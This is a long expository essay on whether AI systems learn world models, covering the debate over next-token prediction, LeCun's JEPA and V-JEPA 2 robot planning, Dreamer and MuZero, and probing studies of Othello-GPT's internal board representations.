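Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that predicting human text can be harder than writing it, so training a model to imitate that text doesn't limit it to the capability of the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. A scientist writes a results section by reporting what the experiment showed, while a predictor has to work out how the experiment would go. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make also takes considerable insight, though making the mistake takes none, so an actress who gets all of a character's errors right isn't as error-prone as the character.

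Yudkowsky concluded that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Readers commenting on the post objected that human brains also predict, and that predicting everything that reaches the retina has no upper limit of difficulty either. In their view, the comparison is meaningless without specifying how well the system has to do each task. Yudkowsky agreed that his claim would be false if it compared perfect performance on both tasks, and said he meant only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That narrower claim is correct and follows from the formula for the ideal predictor. As long as the text depends on something the model doesn't capture, capturing it would lower the loss.

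*Simulators* (Janus, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous author then at the AI company Conjecture, compares a pretrained network to the laws of physics. The laws determine what happens next in any situation and have no aims, although some things that obey them, such as animals, do. Janus calls the network a simulator because it can continue any text one token at a time, and calls the people and events in the text simulacra. The same network can write both a smuggler's plan and a customs officer's search. Janus accepts that the network is trained by behaviour cloning, but says it clones a universe rather than a single demonstrator. People can combine familiar words to describe situations that nobody has written about before, and a network that has learned the rules can continue those descriptions too.

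On this view, a wrong answer is evidence about the simulacrum, the character being simulated, rather than the model, just as a failed exam is evidence about the student rather than the laws of physics. A pretrained model is trained to continue text realistically, so if the prompt reads like the work of someone confused, a confused continuation is the right prediction. This was a useful warning in 2022, when researchers regularly found abilities in GPT-3 that earlier tests had missed. It also makes the view harder to refute, because a defender can blame almost any failure on the prompt.

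Yudkowsky rejects both "imitator" and "simulator". A person can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without becoming like flint, and he sees no reason to expect a predictor of people to think as people do. Some of this disagreement is verbal. Janus describes the text moving forward step by step, which doesn't require a running copy of the author inside the network. The question remains whether the network reaches its predictions by steps like a person's, and measuring the loss can't answer it.

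### What low loss leaves open

Pretraining rewards knowledge of the world only so far as it helps to predict the training text. If a model is trained to predict coin tosses, and each coin is randomly made of copper or nickel but the metal never affects a toss, training gives no reward for working out the metal. Much of what people know how to do, such as how to move the tongue to say "Paris", leaves few traces in what they write.

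Shortcuts are a more serious problem. Suppose every training sequence from the first coin happens to begin with the letter A, and every sequence from the second with B. A network that uses only the letter reaches a loss of 0.47 bits from the first toss, which is better than inferring the coin from the tosses. If we switch the letters, its loss rises to 3 bits per toss, three times the loss from always predicting 50/50, and stays there because the network ignores the tosses. We could not have detected this weakness from the low training loss alone.

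Even the ideal predictor can adapt slowly when the process generating its data changes. In the original game, where nobody swaps the coins, 20 heads in a row bring the odds in favour of the first coin to $9^{20}$ to 1. If somebody then swaps the coin, the predictor needs 20 more tails than heads before it assigns the two coins equal probability. It was ideal only for the process that produced its training data. Janus cautions more generally that many different "laws of physics" may fit the training data equally well and diverge outside it, and that a prompt usually leaves out most of what determined the text that followed.

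In practice, training doesn't produce an ideal predictor. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't factor large numbers, although any web page that lists products followed by their prime factors gives it an incentive to. As one of his commenters objected, we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what the loss favours in principle.

One reason is that a model's weights have limited capacity. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with an early OpenAI researcher, Patel roughly calculated that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, has room for about 0.07 bits per token. Karpathy calls what remains a "hazy recollection" of the documents. This partly supports Sutskever's argument, because a network that can't store the text has to find regularities in it. But the regularities that lower the loss most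 are the most common ones, which needn't be the deepest. For example, a transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately without learning anything like Newton's law.

Sutskever himself doesn't treat good prediction as a guarantee of good generalisation. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he also thinks the period of progress through scaling, roughly 2020 to 2025, is giving way to another age of research.

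### Imitation first, reinforcement afterwards

Pretraining could be worth doing even if the model of the world it produces is patchy. In his October 2025 essay on the Sutton interview, Patel argues that the important question is whether the result helps a system start learning from ground truth, and that it matters little whether people call it a world model or only a model of humans. He compares the objection to imitation with telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop heating it because they plan to serve it cold. He points out that nobody knows how to get a model to olympiad gold by reinforcement learning from a random starting point.

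Imitation helps reinforcement learning largely by making successes frequent enough to learn from. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right. A system that chooses at random succeeds once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so it almost never earns a reward. If it has learned by imitation to choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts.

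In the interview with Patel, Karpathy describes running into the first situation on Universe, an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, hardly ever reached a reward, and so didn't learn. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, and he thinks Universe lacked the representations that come from pretraining. The comparison fits the arithmetic, but it isn't controlled, since computing power and algorithms also improved in the meantime.

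Sutton would reply that a squirrel manages without any pretraining on text. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, answers that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could never learn by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution had already supplied most of that ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He isn't persuaded by AlphaZero's success without human games, because Go is a simple, closed environment. He describes AI companies as summoning ghosts, imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, whereas Sutton wants to build animals. He agrees with Sutton that animals don't do supervised learning and that human choices shape every stage of a language model's training, including the mix of reinforcement learning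 environments.

Patel pointed out a weakness in the comparison with evolution. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse, so evolution must mainly pass on a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds internal circuits for general skills, such as learning from examples in the context window. He suspects that the facts do some harm, because agents rely on them too much and handle situations unlike anything on the internet poorly. He would like researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core. If he is right, a model that has memorised less but kept the same skills should do better on unfamiliar problems, which researchers could test.

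Neither man claims that the combination is certain to work. Patel observes that AI companies reverse the order of evolution, which produced agents that learn from reward and can also imitate when it suits them. The companies build the imitator first and hope that enough reinforcement will make it a coherent agent. He expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first and then build successors that almost certainly follow Sutton's design.

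## The view that world models must be built from observation and action

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks text is the wrong source for a model of the world, however well a system predicts it. He also wants the system to have an explicit transition model that it consults before it acts. LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026).

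### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument is a calculation, which he repeated in the slides for *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have some two million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, so the child has received

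$$2\times 10^{6} \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

The totals are close, but they measure raw signal, not information. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, whereas people write text to tell somebody something. People blind from birth receive almost no visual signal and still understand the physical world, although LeCun counted touch as well as vision in a September 2026 talk, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. The calculation does show that the written record isn't obviously the larger source.

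His comparisons of behaviour are more persuasive. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without having practised. In the September talk, LeCun said that companies have billions of hours of driving data, including the expert drivers' commands, and still can't produce a fully self-driving car by imitation. The cars that come closest rely on a lot of engineering, including explicit world models. But this example is stronger evidence against imitation than against learning from text, because the recordings contain the kind of observations and actions he recommends.

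### An agent that plans

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A preview of it, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), describes six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts where each would lead. A cost module scores the predicted states. A fixed part of it measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent, and a trainable critic estimates future discomfort. A configurator sets up perception, the world model, the cost module and the actor for the task at hand. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can compute how a small change to an action would change the predicted cost, and use gradient descent to improve the plan before the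 agent acts.

LeCun's design is close to Sutton's, which also has perception, a transition model and an estimate of future reward. Sutton and LeCun differ on how the agent should learn. Sutton builds on trial and error, while LeCun expects the model to learn largely by watching. In his slides, LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except to correct the model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome.

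The slides contrast this kind of planning with "action prediction", which maps a state directly to an action without predicting what the action will do. LeCun puts agents built on language models in the second group. That is too strong for current models, which can write out what a command would do before issuing it, and LeCun acknowledges that they compensate by generating a long chain of thought. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats a language model's policy and world model as the same network. LeCun's disagreement is therefore partly about engineering, specifically whether the transition model should be a separate component that a planner can query thousands of times. One theorem implies that a sufficiently general agent contains a transition model anyway.

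In the slides, LeCun defines a "world model" narrowly, as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. He explicitly excludes world simulators, digital twins and video generators. For example, an engineer who wants to control a jet engine that has a thousand sensors needs to predict what happens to temperature and thrust if the fuel flow rises, but does not need a realistic video of the engine. LeCun traces the idea to optimal control, where engineers were planning with such models in the early 1960s.

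### Why predict in an abstract space

Suppose a camera films a road lined with trees, and one pixel showing a leaf is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the next frame. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, so a network trained to minimise that error predicts grey, a value the pixel never takes. Training cannot reduce the expected error below 0.25. Ten thousand such pixels add 2,500 to the loss, while misplacing a car that covers 100 pixels adds at most 200, half from where the car is and half from where the network predicted it. If the leaves sway in a partly predictable way, the network can reduce its loss more by learning to predict leaves than by learning to predict traffic.

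Modern video generators avoid producing a grey average of possible futures by picking one at random, but they still have to generate every detail, down to individual leaves. According to Leiphone, LeCun objects that predicting the next frame is itself a badly posed task. If a camera is filming the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether somebody walks in, which can't be determined from the current frame.

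His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It takes two related inputs, $x$ and $y$, such as a segment of video and the segment that follows. One encoder turns $x$ into a list of numbers $s_x$, and another turns $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor then estimates $s_y$ from $s_x$, and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the real $s_y$. Because the target is a learned summary, the encoder can omit details such as the leaves while keeping the car. An extra variable $z$ can represent important but uncertain details, such as whether the car will turn left or right, so varying $z$ gives different plausible futures.

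With this training, the encoders can output zero for every input, which makes the predictor always right but teaches the network nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary across inputs and makes the numbers as independent of one another as possible, so the encoder has to retain information. Another trains the predictor to match the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

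The encoder selects information by how predictable it is, so it can discard something important, such as the result of a coin toss that decides a football team's choice of end. It can also keep predictable details that are often irrelevant, such as a static background. The variable $z$ and the requirement to retain information both counteract this, but neither takes into account what the agent will later need.

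LeCun's work complicates the claim that text is the problem. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a small JEPA on pairs of text descriptions of the same scene. They treat next-token prediction as a JEPA with worse pairs, each consisting of the start of a document and its continuation. A continuation shares its author's wording and style with the preceding text, so the network uses part of its representation to encode style, whereas two independent captions share only the scene.

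They then compared the text models with DINOv2, a network trained only on images. For each picture and its text, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each network and measured the overlap. Their text JEPA, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. On the same corpus, the JEPA method needed 21.6 million samples to match the result of next-token prediction with 900 million.

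With the right training objective, a network can therefore learn more from text about how things look than language models do. The pairs did add some information from outside the text, because someone or something had to establish that two descriptions fit the same scene. The alignment is also modest, since even at the best score fewer than two of the ten neighbours coincide on average. A representation that resembles a vision network's may still contain nothing about what an action would do.

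### How V-JEPA 2 moves a robot arm

The fullest test of the JEPA idea on a robot is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former group at Meta built. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid patches of each video and trained the network to predict the representation of the missing parts:

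$$\text{minimise}\quad \big\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \big\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the video with patches removed, $y$ is the complete video, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta_y$ marks the patches the predictor must fill in. The model avoids collapse because the weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of $\theta$ and the "sg" operation stops training from adjusting the target to make it easier to predict.

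Actions entered the training only in the second stage, when the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings include failed attempts and have no labels for task or success. Each action is seven numbers that give the changes in the hand's position, the hand's orientation and the gripper's opening between two frames a quarter of a second apart. The predictor learned to predict the next frame's representation from the current one and an action, which makes it a transition model in the strict sense.

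To use it, a person shows the robot a photograph of the goal. The system encodes the photograph as $z_g$ and looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \big\| P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\|_1$$

where $z_k$ is the representation of the current camera image, $s_k$ the position of the arm, and $\hat a_{1:T}$ a candidate sequence of $T$ actions. The planner draws 800 candidates at random, keeps the best, draws new ones near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and plans again. Each action takes 16 seconds to choose.

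Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy pretrained on over a million robot trajectories and then fine-tuned by behaviour cloning on the full dataset that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, planning | Octo, behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
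| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did much better on most tasks that involved objects, using far less robot data. But the two systems differ in their encoders and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning. Small samples and differences in set-up also affect the results. The robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it in the separate grasping test, although it has to grasp a box to place it.

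The system also had substantial human help. For pick-and-place, people supplied photographs of two intermediate goals, the hand holding the object and the object near its destination, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, and the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but about half as long. Replanning after every step corrects such errors, but errors accumulate when the model has to predict many steps ahead, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

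### Practising in imagination

A system can also use a transition model to train a policy in advance. The delivery robot could simulate thousands of trips using its table of doors and improve its policy from the simulated rewards, all without moving. Then it wouldn't need to search when a parcel arrived.

Dreamer, a series of agents whose development was led by Danijar Hafner, uses this method. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a dynamics network predicts how an action changes those numbers, and another network predicts reward. The agent then learns its policy from sequences that the model generates. The third version, DreamerV3, used one set of settings on more than 150 tasks and outperformed methods specialised for them. It was also the first agent to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

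Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent, Dreamer 4, only on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it play the game itself. The agent first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions, then cloned their behaviour and learned to predict rewards. Finally, it practised inside its own model, starting each imagined sequence from a moment in the recordings. Training made an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse, while a penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one.

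Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find one. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long games, and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent. A policy trained to copy human play, built on the pretrained text and image model Gemma 3, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. VPT, an older copying agent trained on 270,000 hours of video, mostly got no further than sticks. Training inside a world model improved on copying most at the hardest steps, where one would expect copying to fall short. As with V-JEPA 2, people had broken the task into subgoals, here a fixed list that guided the agent towards the diamond.

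The model learned mostly from watching video. When the researchers kept all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, the model gained 85 per cent of the benefit of full labels on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. They also withheld all the actions from two regions of the game, one filled with lava and the other with black towers. The model still gained 76 and 80 per cent of the benefit there, so it had applied what it learned about actions to places it had seen only in unlabelled video.

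### MuZero, and whether anyone has done this yet

DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learns a model and searches with it while playing. It has three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

MuZero learns three functions. The first turns the observed board or screen into an internal state. The second takes a state and a possible move and predicts the reward and the next state. The third takes a state and returns promising moves and a value. MuZero uses these functions to search a tree of possible continuations before each move. It trains them to predict rewards, values and the moves its own search preferred, and the internal state doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn them. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games.

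MuZero's model retains information that helps predict its own score, so a MuZero trained to win at chess may not contain the information needed to play for a different goal. V-JEPA 2 receives its goal only after training, so its model has to retain a wider range of information.

MuZero learns a model and plans with it, so Sutton's 2026 remark that the field has no instance of this is wrong if taken literally. Javed qualified the remark by saying that no agent has yet done this with abstractions it discovered itself. Whether that is true depends on which abstractions he means. MuZero's internal states are abstract and nobody designed them. But each step of its plan is a single move in the game, each step of V-JEPA 2's plan is a short movement of a robot arm, and people chose the subgoals for both V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4. None of these agents discovered for itself that "pick up the cup" is a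 useful unit to plan with. Sutton's options are meant to provide such units, and so is LeCun's proposed hierarchical JEPA. It would plan a trip from New York to Paris as "get to the airport" and "catch a plane", then plan each part in more detail, but it remains a long-term aim.

### Video generators as world models

Other companies are pursuing the approach LeCun rejects. According to Leiphone, the makers of generators such as Sora and Genie expect the laws of physics to emerge once the predicted frames are realistic enough. The natural test is to let someone act inside the video and see whether it responds correctly.

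In 2025, Hafner and colleagues tested world models by having a person attempt 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside each one. The person could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, 5 in the large version of a generator called Oasis, and none in another called Lucid. In Oasis, after a player placed a few blocks, large structures appeared that the player hadn't built. The model was apparently continuing the video as such videos usually continue, instead of predicting the effects of this player's actions. People who call language models imitators would predict this failure, but here it occurred in a model that was not trained on text.

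Dreamer 4's success also counts against LeCun's more sweeping statements. Its model is a kind of video generator, because it learned its compressed representation by reconstructing pixels and can draw the future it predicts. Generating images evidently doesn't prevent a model from being useful for control. The model was still limited by a memory of 9.6 seconds and an inventory whose contents sometimes changed. Hafner and colleagues couldn't run the same tasks in Genie 3, which accepts only camera movements and a single "interact" button, but they write that models of its type still struggle with the precise physics of objects.

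Assran and colleagues fine-tuned Cosmos, a generator trained on 20 million hours of video, on robot data and tested it on real robots. It reached the target position in 80 per cent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 placed the cup in 80 per cent of trials and the box in 50 per cent. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, even though it considered a tenth as many candidate actions as V-JEPA 2. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from slowness more than from a poor model of physics.

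### Policies that also predict

A system needn't choose between predicting and acting. Zhu describes world-action models, which learn future observations and actions together. Write $h$ for the history so far, $a$ for the next action and $o'$ for the next observation. Their joint probability splits in two ways:

$$p(a, o' \mid h) = p(a \mid h)\,p(o' \mid h, a) = p(o' \mid h)\,p(a \mid h, o')$$

The first version is a policy followed by a transition model. The second predicts the next observation and then infers which action would produce it. For example, a robot might predict an image of the cup in the air and then infer the movement that lifts it. Learning the term $p(o' \mid h)$ requires no record of actions, so a model can learn it from ordinary video.

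Dreamer 4 provides a test in Minecraft of whether learning to predict helps a policy. Before any practice in imagination, its policy already did better than one cloned from the same recordings but built on Gemma 3, which had used far more data and computation in pretraining. Learning to predict what happens in the game was evidently better preparation for playing it than general knowledge from text and images. Results on physical robots have been weaker. Assran and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier work on controlling robots with action-conditioned video generators had shown only limited results.

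### How narrow these systems are

The main objection to this programme is that its successes are all narrow. V-JEPA 2 moves cups and boxes on a table, Dreamer 4 plays one game, and MuZero had to train separately for each game it played. A single language model writes software, proves theorems and answers questions about almost any subject. LeCun grants much of this, and he begins his slides by asking why a system that can pass the bar exam can't clear a dinner table.

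LeCun can reply that language models get their breadth from people, who have already divided the world into cups, contracts and theorems in the text they write. A network that learns from video has to find those divisions itself. This explains why learning from video is slower, but doesn't show that it will get further. It is also a reason to combine the two, as Assran and colleagues did when they connected their video encoder to a language model. The combined model set records for its size on several tests of video question answering. Using text for concepts and video for physics would fit LeCun's argument that text alone isn't enough, but would go against his advice to give up on language models.

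AMI hasn't yet shown what its version can do. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

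## What probes find inside trained models

LeCun's systems contain a transition model by design, but a network trained to predict sequences has no built-in model of the world, so researchers have to look for one in its activations. Most have looked for a state representation.

### Reading a network and editing it

At every position in a sequence, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers. To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many sequences whose true state is known, records these numbers, and trains a small classifier to predict the state from them. For one square of a board, which can be empty, black or white, a linear probe is

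$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ holds one row of weights for each of the three answers. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. The researcher then tests the probe on new sequences.

A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, which lets it find more complicated patterns, but it may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about the best-known experiment of this kind. One safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

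Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations until the probe's output indicates a different state, run the remaining layers, and check whether the network's output fits the altered state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a game of Othello in which a caller out of sight announces next moves that are nearly always legal. The player then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. Editing the activations is like moving one seed and listening for whether the next call changes.

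### A board reconstructed from moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the current colours.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 25 million weights on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, was not given the rules, a board, or the information that square B4 is next to C4. Its most likely next move was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and only 0.01 per cent of the time afterwards. A version trained on about 140,000 championship games still had an error rate of 5.17 per cent after training.

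The model hadn't simply memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular move, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Linear probes for black, white and empty had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer. Two-layer probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with 26.2 per cent on the untrained network.

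The researchers then edited the board. They used gradient descent, but on the activations instead of the weights:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board they wanted the probe to output, $L$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because the network partly restored the true board from the earlier moves. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the network's most likely moves, and counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The network averaged 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it.

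The edit also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, where it reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because a table of memorised sequences would have no entry for a board that can't occur, yet the network's predictions followed the rules on it.

### Mine and yours

Earlier linear probes did surprisingly badly because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

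This matters because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. A linear probe would need weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold $c$ such that $am + bt$ is above $c$ for black discs and below it for white ones. The two black cases require $a + b > c$ and $-a - b > c$, and adding them gives $c < 0$. The two white cases require $a - b < c$ and $-a + b < c$, which gives $c > 0$. These results contradict each other, so no such probe exists, even if the network stores both $m$ and $t$ perfectly. A two-layer probe can do the multiplication itself, so the worry about nonlinear probes was partly right, although the multiplication is much simpler than tracking the board.

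The simpler description also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations, which left 0.10 mistakes on average. Erasing discs in the same way left 0.02.

They describe their result as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. The result also means that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent. There are only a few sensible ways to describe an Othello board, but nobody has a list of the categories a language model might use.

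Later experiments repeated the finding in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than probing for the board, and reported that the aligned representations were highly similar. This method avoids choosing categories in advance, but the representations might be similar partly because the models process the same list of moves. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

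Before the work on Othello-GPT, Toshniwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models trained on chess games appear to track the board, but they didn't examine how. In 2024, Karvonen probed a chess model and found a representation comparable to the one in Othello-GPT.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) describes a one-layer Othello model that predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the full-sized model. Editing the board representation changed a four-layer model's moves in the expected way, but it didn't do so in the one-layer model. The one-layer model therefore represented the board without using that representation to choose moves, which a probe alone could not have revealed.

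### What the list of moves gives away

An untrained network let probes get about 74 per cent of squares right, which sounds high for a network that has learned nothing. Many squares are empty, and the list of moves shows which ones. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that every probe score needs two reference points. The floor is what some simple description of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. The score that matters is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

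$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The highest possible accuracy for an Othello probe is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. To set a baseline, Garg trained classifiers that had information about which player placed each disc but did not compute how later moves flipped it. They reached 80 per cent accuracy. A probe can therefore score 80 per cent without any information about flips, which is more than comparison with an untrained network had suggested.

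The original linear probe, at 74 per cent, scores $(0.74 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = -0.30$ and so gives no evidence of a board. The "mine and yours" probe has a floor of 81 per cent and an accuracy of 99 per cent, and Garg calculates that it recovers 92 per cent of the gap. The vacuum-cleaner definition requires that no equally simple function can read the fact from the input. The floor makes this requirement measurable, and Othello-GPT meets it.

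### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to track the board more messily than a person, who would update it after every move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports individual neurons that apply rules to small parts of the board. Roughly, if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, one of these neurons shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The shift is wrong when B4 or C4 already belonged to the player who made the move, and later layers then correct it.

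Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a small group of them almost perfectly. "Clock" neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early on. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a concise algorithm.

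Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then switched off the neurons tied to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. Away from the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76 per cent of cases where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference shows that these neurons do what their trees describe. But in most cases the probability didn't fall that far, so other mechanisms must also support the move.

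Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer of the network than the complete correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that ignores part of the board may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in late positions, leaving an average of 0.11 mistakes compared with 1.99 without the edit, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

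Several readers of Lin and colleagues' post questioned whether a collection of local checks differs from an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves is also a long series of local checks at the level of the processor. If a short description could generate all the network's rules, the rules would amount to an algorithm run in parallel.

### From the board to the rules

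A transition model of Othello takes a board and a move and returns the next board. Anyone can use Othello-GPT this way by adding a candidate move to the list of moves, running the network again and probing the result. But these experiments provide no evidence that the network itself compares the boards that different moves would lead to, and training it to predict random legal moves wouldn't reward it for doing so.

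The network's structure also makes step-by-step updating difficult. Another reader of the same post explained that the finished board appears only in the later layers, so the early layers can't use it when they process the next move. The network therefore has to work out each board afresh from the list of moves. It has only eight layers for this, but updating the board one move at a time could take up to 60 steps. The closest thing to a transition anyone has found in the network is a record of which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues read this record with linear probes and changed the network's predictions by editing it.

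In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a pair of games to try to separate the board from the rules. In one Othello variant, only the two end discs of a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear. A third is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

The networks shared a representation of the board across the two games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as a probe trained on that other game. In the scrambled version, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but rotating one set to match the other raised the similarity to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gave only 0.68.

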